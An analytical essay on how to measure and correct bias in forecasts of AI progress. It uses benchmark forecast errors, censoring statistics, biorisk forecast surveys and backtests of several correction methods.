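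Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. This mistake could affect many benchmark forecasts. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points each year expects 10% three years later, while one who doubles the score each year expects 32%. The mistake will make forecasters underestimate progress most on the hardest new tests, where scores start near zero.

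The errors didn't all go in the same direction. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue in 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Leaders of AI companies were slightly overoptimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, an error of zero to +12 months. That error is much smaller than the survey's apparent 28-year error on mathematics and has the opposite sign.

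Todd's comparison is also slightly biased toward finding underestimates because he made it before the end of 2026. We already know a year-end forecast was too low if the score has passed it, but we can't tell whether one was too high until the year ends. The gaps on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this to matter much, but it could matter for close cases such as revenue.

### Who makes the predictions that people score

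Loud public predictions show the opposite pattern from expert panels. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site considers the loudest ones. By September 2026 it had settled five of 11, and four of those had overestimated AI progress. Three of those four were that, by 2025, AI would write 90% of code, AI would be smarter than any human, and AI agents would join the workforce. The one correct prediction was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, to which the 2022 tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

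People tend to notice bold predictions, so a list of prominent ones will include many that expect rapid progress. Target dates also skew the recorded errors toward predictions that were too early, because by 2026 a prediction for 2025 can already have failed that way, while a prediction for 2050 can be wrong only if the event has already happened. Grades also depend on how success is defined. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training to become radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marked this wrong because the number of radiologists kept growing, but a test of how well AI reads scans might have led to a different grade.

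A list of surprises can be just as one-sided. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of risks from AI, cites Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 survey as evidence that AI has surprised experts for over a decade. These examples show that large underestimates happen, but not how often, because they were chosen to illustrate surprises.

Forecasters select themselves, even in a contest open to everyone. Steinhardt suspected that experts who register forecasts are more likely to be right than colleagues who don't. But the best-informed people may stay out. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament said they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew the unreleased GPT-4's score. When such people don't take part, the remaining forecasts of fast-moving benchmarks look worse.

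### Why early arrivals make good forecasters look biased

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can also seem to badly underestimate progress if an analyst looks only at milestones that have already arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent milestones a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance every year for those that haven't arrived, and these probabilities are exactly right. After two years, about 13 milestones will have arrived, on average after one year. All 13 are early compared with the ten-year median, with an average error of −9 years.

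| Years since the forecasts | Milestones that have arrived | Their average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | −9.0 |
| 5 | 29 | −7.6 |
| 10 | 50 | −5.6 |
| 20 | 75 | −2.2 |

The apparent bias shrinks as more milestones arrive, but it takes decades to disappear. It would eventually reach +4.4 years, because a few milestones would take a very long time and raise the average wait above the median.

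The remedy is to include the milestones that haven't arrived. Statisticians call such observations censored: the analyst doesn't know how long each one will take, but does know that it has already taken longer than two years. The analyst then looks for the waiting-time distribution that makes the whole record most probable. A milestone that arrived after time t contributes f(t), the probability density of arriving then. A milestone that is still missing after time T contributes S(T), the probability of waiting longer than that. The quantity to maximise is

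likelihood = (product of f(t) over arrivals) × (product of S(T) over the rest)

If the yearly chance is constant, this has a simple solution. The analyst adds up all the waiting so far, including the unfinished waits, and divides by the number of arrivals to get the average wait. Multiplying by ln 2 gives the median:

estimated median = 0.693 × (13 × 1 + 87 × 2)/13 = 10.0 years

This matches the forecast, so the apparent bias disappears. If 30 milestones had instead arrived after an average of about one year, the average error of the resolved milestones would still be about −9 years, but the estimated median would be 3.9 years, because 30 is far too many arrivals that early for a median of ten years. Unlike the average resolved error, the censored estimate can be used to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one who underestimates progress.

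For milestones with different forecast medians, the analyst first divides each wait by its own median. The same formula then gives the ratio of actual to forecast waiting times, and a ratio below 1 means progress was faster than forecast. With only 13 arrivals, the 95% range for the median is about six to 17 years, and it would be wider if one breakthrough had caused several of them. The analyst also needs the full original list, since a list drawn up afterwards would probably leave out milestones that nobody reached.

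The mathematics forecast from December 2024 gave a median of 2054 for solving a major problem. If the chance of success were the same every year, there would be about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. A solution that early looks like strong evidence of bias if the analyst chose this milestone in advance, but the 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. If 39 independent milestones all had a true median of 2054, the chance that at least one would arrive by September 2026 would be about 80%. The real tasks had a range of medians and were not independent, so this calculation doesn't rule out bias in the survey, but it does show that an analyst shouldn't judge a whole survey by its most surprising result.

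Censoring affects the early predictions of human-level AI in the opposite direction. If someone in 1960 gave a median arrival date of 1980 and assumed a constant yearly chance, their forecast still implied a 16% chance that it would arrive after 2012. The 95 predictions also aren't 95 separate tests, because they all concern the arrival of one technology.

### Whether the bias changed in November 2022

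Benchmark questions with fixed dates give the fairest comparison, because they resolve on schedule however fast progress is. The errors on these questions don't support the idea that forecasters switched from underestimating progress to overestimating it after ChatGPT's release. Forecasters usually expected too little from language models in 2021 and 2022, and most still did in 2025. Some forecasts were accurate in both periods. Steinhardt and Metaculus came close in July 2022, and the median forecast in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* was within a percentage point of the actual FrontierMath score.

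The evidence for a change in size is also weak. The 2021 errors on MATH and MMLU were −1.94 and −0.47 in log-odds. Todd's errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro would be about −3.5 and −1.3 even if those scores rise no further by the end of 2026. The later errors are larger by 1.2 on average, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.3. The two pairs also cover different tests, forecasting periods and forecasters, so even a clear difference wouldn't show that chatbots caused it.

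Experts may have shifted from overestimating AI progress to underestimating it over a longer period. The known failed forecasts from the early decades predicted human-level AI too soon, whereas recent forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low. But these are different kinds of forecasts, and the early set could contain only overestimates. A direct test would need the same people to have answered the same kinds of short-range questions before and after November 2022. The 2022 tournament closed a month before that date, and the expert panel started more than two years after it. AI Impacts' surveys span the date, but most of their milestones either haven't been reached or have no agreed arrival date.

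An analyst who treated ChatGPT's release as a break and discarded all earlier records would therefore lose benchmark errors that were mostly in the same direction as the later ones. A break in 2024 may be more plausible. Todd cites evidence that AI progress sped up then, and says that in early 2025 he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. Such a speed-up would have made existing underestimates larger without changing their direction. But an analyst who moves the proposed break from 2022 to 2024 after seeing the errors has searched the data for a date, and so needs stronger evidence for it.

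## Whether bias carries over between kinds of question

If an expert generally expects too little of AI, an analyst who finds that the expert underestimates AI's test scores can reasonably raise the expert's forecasts of AI companies' revenue or of catastrophic risk too. But an expert can underestimate test scores while overestimating how strongly society will respond to them, and a correction learned from the scores would then make the other forecasts worse.

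### A survey of forecasts for 2025

A survey in which the same people forecast several kinds of outcome for the same date can help test whether bias carries over between them. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes one that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast the best AI scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, the revenue of three AI companies, public concern about technology, and OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models are.

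According to Epoch AI, most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from this, such as human extinction, above 10%. They were unusually bullish about AI, and their errors may not resemble those of AI researchers in general.

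Errors in the table are in log-odds for percentages and in natural logarithms for RE-Bench and revenue. A positive error means the median forecast was too high.

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
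| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.64 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.18 |

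The four benchmark forecasts were mostly close. Their errors in log-odds average −0.27, with a standard error of 0.34, so they show no clear bias. But revenue was almost twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. All seven errors average −0.08, so correcting every forecast by that average would have barely changed them.

Overconfidence also varied by kind of question. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 81% of these ranges contained the result for the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue and 73% for public concern.

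Results were mixed on OpenAI's risk ratings, which ran from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would do the same, and both rose. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts that rise as having happened, but Binksmith and colleagues had doubted in May 2025 that anyone could settle the question, because OpenAI had just changed its rating system. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, so nobody can score the 40% forecast for that category. Three outcomes, one of them disputable, are too few to estimate a bias.

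### Errors that came from the survey itself

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the survey's figure by their expected growth, the median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, while it actually grew about 4.8 times. On the log scale, misjudged growth then accounts for −0.33 of the error and the outdated figure for −0.31. The survey's starting figure for Cybench was also outdated. It gave 35% as the best score, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, a difference of 0.42 in log-odds compared with a total error of 1.03. An analyst shouldn't carry over the part of each error that came from an outdated figure to a forecast that starts from current figures.

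The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it, or roughly −1.7 and +0.4 in log-odds. An analyst judging one respondent therefore needs to know when that person answered.

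Some of the pattern also appeared in a second crowd. At one point, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had forecasts of $20.6 billion for revenue, 90.2% for SWE-bench Verified and 59.8% for FrontierMath. The revenue forecast was too low, and both benchmark forecasts were too high.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

An older set of forecasts shows more clearly how pooling can hide biases. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. The review checked where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

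Taken together, the forecasts on all 69 questions showed no sign of bias. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market values, though chance could explain that. An analyst who looked only at the overall result would have left the benchmark forecasts uncorrected, despite good evidence that they were too low.

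Some of the other measures were only loosely related to AI. Several computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference dates. These forecasts may have been too high for reasons largely unrelated to expectations of AI.

Even "economic questions" may be too broad a category, since the 2025 survey underestimated revenue. One team made opposite errors about a single company. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the *AI 2027* scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's 2025 revenue but forecast its valuation growth too early. The scenario had AI company valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI's had reached that level only as of October.

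Differences between fields can be larger still. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts in the two fields were not necessarily the same people, but adjusting all expert forecasts on the assumption that experts expect too little progress would have made the climate forecasts worse.

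### Technical records and political forecasts

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that reputations earned on technical questions don't transfer to political ones. ("Alpha" is a finance term for an edge over the market.) Nardo says the best AI forecasters earned their reputations partly by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts of technical progress, but the future of AI now depends increasingly on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. Forecasters can't use this method to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate, or how voters will respond to job losses.

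Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly described the path from text predictors to chatbots and then to AI agents, and was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, which didn't happen to the extent it described. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

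Independent grading gives this argument some support. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which 19 were fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The grader had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, but didn't publish separate counts and spent only about an hour on the grading. How far ahead the predictions were may explain part of the difference. Seven of nine predictions for 2022 were fully right, compared with seven of 16 for 2024, so if more of the later predictions were about society, that alone would make claims about society look worse.

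The dividing line is also less clear than Nardo suggests. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage and AI agents to come from training language models on games. He had foreseen the conflict between the United States and China over chips, but dated it two years too late. Nardo also lists a correct revenue forecast among the "mostly technical" successes, though it could as easily count as economic.

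The 2025 survey offers a little evidence against the argument. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three staff members who shared their names did particularly well compared with other respondents on public concern. Their worst results were on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. However, this is only one question about society and three people from one organisation.

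Nardo's argument is mainly about skill, but correcting for bias requires evidence that political forecasts err in a known direction. The essay's forecast of propaganda and the survey's forecast of public concern were both too high, but two examples don't establish a general bias. An analyst who has only a record of technical forecasts should therefore leave a political forecast's central estimate roughly unchanged and widen its range.

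### Sharing part of a correction

The statistical remedy is to estimate a separate bias for each kind of question and let the kinds inform one another only as far as their biases are related. Suppose a forecaster's biases on two kinds of question each vary around zero with variance T, and have a correlation of ρ. The analyst has n errors of the first kind, with average ē and noise variance σ², and none of the second. The best estimate is

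estimated bias on the second kind = ρ × T/(T + σ²/n) × ē

The fraction is the pooling weight, and ρ determines how much of the result carries over. The table, for 20 errors and T = σ² = 1, compares this partial correction with copying ē in full. Without any correction, the expected squared miss is 1.

| Correlation ρ | Share of ē to carry over | Expected squared miss, partial correction | Expected squared miss, full correction |
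|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Copying the full correction is better than making none only if ρ exceeds ½ + σ²/(2nT), which is 0.525 here. Even a very long record of benchmark errors can't lower this threshold below one half.

A few errors on the same kind of question quickly outweigh many errors on another kind. Suppose 20 benchmark errors average −1 and ρ is 0.3, so the first estimate of the revenue bias is −0.29. If the next three revenue errors average +0.5, they get 73% of the weight, and the estimate becomes +0.29.

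To choose ρ, it helps to separate errors that everyone makes from differences between people:

bias of person i on kind k = gₖ + pᵢ + remainder

Here gₖ is the bias that the whole group has on one kind of question, and pᵢ is one person's tendency to expect more or less than colleagues on every kind. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated. Respondents' errors have the same correlations because they all faced the same outcomes, which is evidence that pᵢ carries over. The median errors were negative for revenue and positive for public concern, which suggests that gₖ doesn't carry over.

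The analyst can carry over part of the difference between an expert and their colleagues, rather than the expert's own error. Suppose the group's benchmark errors average −1 and the expert's average −0.4, so the expert is 0.6 above the group. If the group's revenue bias is −0.6 and half of the difference carries over, the expert's estimated revenue bias is −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3. For a kind of question with no known outcomes, the analyst can estimate how the expert will differ from colleagues, but not whether the whole group's forecasts are too high or too low.

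As with break dates, the analyst should define the kinds before calculating the errors. Defining them narrowly leaves fewer errors in each.

### From virology tests to laboratory work

Forecasts about AI and biology show how the direction of an error can change as questions move closer to actual harm. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems in laboratory experiments.

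*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that most participants expected AI to match a team of virologists on a virology test only after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

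The participants also estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

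Although the condition had already been met, a later survey casts doubt on whether the experts' real estimate should have been 1.5% all along. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after the o3 result was public. Their median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though their question covered slightly more kinds of disaster. The samples were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people may not revise their estimates as far as their "if" answers imply.

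The 77 respondents also predicted the result of a randomised trial. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

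Forecasts in the same field therefore had errors with opposite signs in the same year. Experts underestimated AI's score on a virology test, but forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, with an error of about +1.9 in log-odds. Correcting for the error on the test would have raised the 27% forecast and made it worse. Virologists, whose median was 40%, were the furthest off, and superforecasters, at 16%, were the closest.

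Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, which may be too low because newer models are more capable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models on the Virology Capabilities Test, another test of laboratory knowledge, compared with 31% for human experts. But it cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

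### Beliefs about acceleration and catastrophe

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about harm. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, in which AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation.

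The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were close, at 20.5% and 18%. But the groups still disagreed widely about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all such events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap.

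With only 18 participants, the exact numbers mean little. METR later estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which may make 8% look low, but that estimate isn't evidence about which group is right about disasters.

In larger samples, short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run beliefs to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

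These results don't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Accuracy measured on a few dozen questions is noisy, which can hide a weak relationship. Even a strong correlation would show only that accurate forecasters tend to hold a certain view. An analyst would need outcomes to learn whether that view is biased, and outcomes for rare disasters accumulate far too slowly. If the true yearly risk of an epidemic is either 0.3% or 1.5%, it would take almost 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

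### Correcting the date and not the harm

When a capability arrives and whether it causes harm are separate parts of a risk estimate:

P(harm) = P(arrives) × P(harm if it arrives) + P(doesn't arrive) × P(harm if it doesn't)

An expert's past errors about dates are evidence about whether their estimate of P(arrives) is too high or too low, but not about whether their estimates of the two probabilities of harm are.

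Suppose an expert gives a dangerous capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. They put the risk of a disaster by then at 5% if the capability arrives and 0.5% if it doesn't. Their overall risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%. The expert's record on similar milestones suggests that the 20% should be 50%, which multiplies the odds of arrival by four. With that correction, the overall risk rises to 2.75%.

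If the analyst instead multiplied the odds of disaster by four, the overall risk would be 5.4%. That is more than the 5% the expert would give if the capability were certain to arrive, so the shortcut changes the expert's estimate of the danger without any evidence about it.

The 5% estimate for the probability of harm after arrival may also need correcting, but the direction is unclear. An early arrival leaves less time to prepare safeguards, so the estimate could be too low. The laboratory trial suggests that people can overestimate how much a capability helps in practice, which could make it too high. This uncertainty can affect the overall risk more than the arrival date does. If the chance of arrival is corrected to 50%, a plausible range of 1% to 10% for the risk after arrival puts the overall risk between 0.75% and 5.25%.

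## The five approaches applied to successive AI forecasts

Since 2021, several panels have forecast AI benchmark scores about a year ahead, so an analyst can test the five approaches on real errors. At each forecast date, the analyst corrects the new forecasts using only the errors known by then, and later compares the corrected forecasts with the actual scores.

### Three rounds of forecasts

| Forecast made | Benchmark and panel | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
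|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022, for June 2023 | MATH, Metaculus | 74% | 69.6% | +0.22 |
| Summer 2022, for June 2023 | MATH, Hypermind | 64.1% | 69.6% | −0.25 |
| Summer 2022, for June 2023 | MMLU, Metaculus | about 83% | 86.4% | −0.26 |
| Summer 2022, for June 2023 | MMLU, Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | −0.88 |
| Winter 2024–25, for end of 2025 | Cybench, AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
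| Winter 2024–25, for end of 2025 | OSWorld, AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| Winter 2024–25, for end of 2025 | FrontierMath, AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| Winter 2024–25, for end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| 2025, for end of 2026 | FrontierMath, expert panel | 43% (interpolated) | 94% | −3.05 |
| 2025, for end of 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), expert panel | 14% | 53% | −1.94 |

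The 2022 medians come from Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the median expert's FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 (31%), 2027 (55%) and 2030 (75%). The panel didn't ask about 2026, so for that year the table uses the midpoint in log-odds between the 2025 and 2027 forecasts. The same panel's programming forecast comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the 2026 results come from Todd. The errors in the FrontierMath and programming forecasts will grow if scores rise again before the end of the year.

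Metaculus and Hypermind forecast the same two outcomes in 2022, so each outcome should count once, with the average of the two crowds' errors. Those averages are −0.02 for MATH and −0.57 for MMLU. The mean errors for the three rounds are then −0.29, −0.27 and −2.49. An analyst would also have had the two errors from Hypermind's 2021 contest, −1.94 for MATH and −0.47 for MMLU, which average about −1.2.

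### The first chance to correct, in July 2022

The 2021 errors became known on 30 June 2022, just before the next forecasts. With only one earlier round, the plain average and the faded average are the same, and neither of the break dates considered below had happened yet. Both approaches would have added 1.2 to every forecast in log-odds. (A drift model that starts from a bias of zero would have added slightly less.)

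This would have improved only one of the four forecasts in the table, Hypermind's for MMLU. It would have raised the Metaculus forecast for MATH from 74% to about 90%, further from the actual result of 69.6%. The average error over the two questions would have gone from −0.29 to +0.91.

Forecasters had noticed the 2021 results themselves. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* quotes a participant in the 2022 tournament who took them as a warning not to underestimate progress. Steinhardt also avoided overestimating it. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 percentage points a month, which would have brought them to 85.1% by June 2023. Based on how progress on other benchmarks had slowed after early jumps, he assumed 60% of that pace and forecast 71%.

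Hypermind's forecasters adjusted less. Their errors averaged −0.56, so half the correction would have removed almost all of their bias, while the full correction would have left a slightly larger bias in the opposite direction. The best correction therefore depended on which crowd the analyst used, even though both crowds could read the same results.

### Corrections before the 2025 and 2026 results

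The next table repeats the comparison for the two later rounds. Fading weights each forecast by its date, with half-lives of three years and one year. The drift model assumes a noise variance of 0.5 and a bias that typically moves by half a unit a year. Its initial bias estimate is zero, with a variance of 1. The two break dates are ChatGPT's release and the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024.

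| Approach | Correction, 2025 round | Average error left | Correction, 2026 round | Average error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | +0.75 | +0.48 | +0.51 | −2.0 |
| Fading, three-year half-life | +0.70 | +0.43 | +0.41 | −2.1 |
| Fading, one-year half-life | +0.60 | +0.33 | +0.31 | −2.2 |
| Drifting bias | +0.53 | +0.26 | +0.31 | −2.2 |
| Break in November 2022 | 0 | −0.27 | +0.27 | −2.2 |
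| Break at o3 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.40 | −2.9 |
| No correction | 0 | −0.27 | 0 | −2.5 |

Each correction moves every forecast in a round by the same amount, so the approach that brings the average error closest to zero also has the smallest squared error in that round.

In January 2025, an analyst who believed in a break at ChatGPT's release had no usable errors, because all the earlier forecasts predated it. The analyst therefore made no correction, which turned out well. Correcting with the whole record did worst, mainly because of the single MATH error of −1.94 from 2021. But the differences between approaches are too small to rank them with any confidence from four results.

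For the 2026 round, suppose the analyst makes the correction on 20 December 2025, when the programming survey closed, and treats the 2025 scores as final, which gives the analyst eleven days of foresight. The order now reverses, and using the whole record does best. A break anywhere in 2023 or most of 2024 would give the same answer as one in November 2022, because the record contains no forecasts between those dates.

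Using the date of the o3 announcement as the cutoff for past errors makes the corrected forecasts less accurate. According to AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 ranked respondents answered the 2025 survey after the announcement, but separate medians for the two groups are available only for FrontierMath, where the later group's median was about ten points too high. An analyst who kept only that error would have lowered the 2026 forecasts just before scores rose far above those forecasts.

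### Whether the good results of 2025 hid a needed correction

The 2025 errors were small on average, so weighting them heavily shrank the correction for 2026, from 0.51 with the whole record to 0.27 with a break in 2022. A correction of about 2.5 was needed, so discounting the old errors lost about a tenth of that. The FrontierMath result was 94%. The forecast was 43%, which the whole-record correction would have raised to 55% and the smaller one to 49%.

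Leaving out the 2021 contest makes the choice of approach matter even less. The 2022 and 2025 rounds have almost the same average, so using the whole record, either half-life or the 2022 break gives a correction of 0.27 or 0.28. No weighting of past errors can produce a correction larger than the largest error, and apart from MATH in 2021, no error in the record was much above 1.

The FrontierMath error has two parts. The panel expected 31% at the end of 2025 and the score was 40.7%, which accounts for −0.42 in log-odds. An analyst could have seen this in December and corrected for it, which would have raised the 2026 forecast to 53%. The other −2.63 came from underestimating growth during 2026. The interpolated forecast implied a rise of 0.5 in log-odds over that year, and the actual rise by September was 3.1.

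Some panellists had already drawn on older benchmarks. One cited the rise in MATH scores from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024 as a reason to expect fast progress. Others thought the fastest gains were over.

A trend line would have come closer than any of the bias corrections. The best FrontierMath score was 19% in April 2025, and a straight line in log-odds through that score and the December score reaches 76% at the end of 2026. But a trend line can also overshoot, as it did in Steinhardt's calculation for MATH, so it is best used as a second forecast alongside the expert's.

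### How many independent errors there are

Ten errors over four rounds are a small sample, and they provide less evidence than ten unrelated errors would, because scores rise on many benchmarks at once when a lab releases a better model. Epoch AI notes that performance on FrontierMath and OSWorld is quite correlated with performance on the more obviously coding-related tests, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying level of capability. A forecaster who misjudges that level will be wrong about all of these benchmarks.

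Suppose n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of independent errors has variance σ²/n, so the correlated errors are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With the four errors from 2025 and ρ = 0.5, that is 4/2.5 = 1.6. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a hundred benchmarks from one year would be worth less than two independent errors.

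Correlation also makes the scatter within a round an underestimate of the errors' true variance, because the scatter doesn't include the error that the forecasts share. At ρ = 0.5, the true variance is twice the one calculated from the scatter. Allowing for both effects raises the standard error of the 2025 average from 0.34 to 0.76. The "nearly unbiased" result of −0.27 is then compatible with a bias of −1.5 or of +1.

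An analyst can estimate ρ by comparing how much errors vary between rounds with how much they vary within a round. The eight errors known in December 2025 give an estimate of about 0.1, and adding the two from 2026 raises it to about 0.6. Both estimates are very rough, but they show that the earlier record gave little warning of a shock that would hit every benchmark at once. At ρ = 0.6, a round of two errors is worth 1.25 independent ones and a round of four is worth 1.4, so the ten errors together are worth about five, or roughly one per round.

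A single round of large errors could mean that the panel's bias changed in 2025, or that its bias stayed the same and AI progress was unusually fast that year. There are too few rounds for an analyst to tell which.

Larger panels don't solve the problem, partly because forecasters influence one another. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that discussion during the 2022 tournament reduced the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI by 38%. Panels can also be smaller than they look. Only nine AI specialists answered the question about advanced AI.

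### How much the corrections depend on the data

The choice of panel affects the results about as much as the choice of approach. The whole-record correction for 2025 would be 0.61 if the analyst used only Metaculus for the 2022 round, and 0.88 with only Hypermind. The later rounds used different panels, so changes between rounds may reflect who was answering.

The same forecasters can expect too much progress over a short horizon and too little over a longer one. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected a MATH score of 74% in 2023 and 88% in 2025. In log-odds, the first forecast was too high by 0.22 and the second was too low by at least 0.91, because Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

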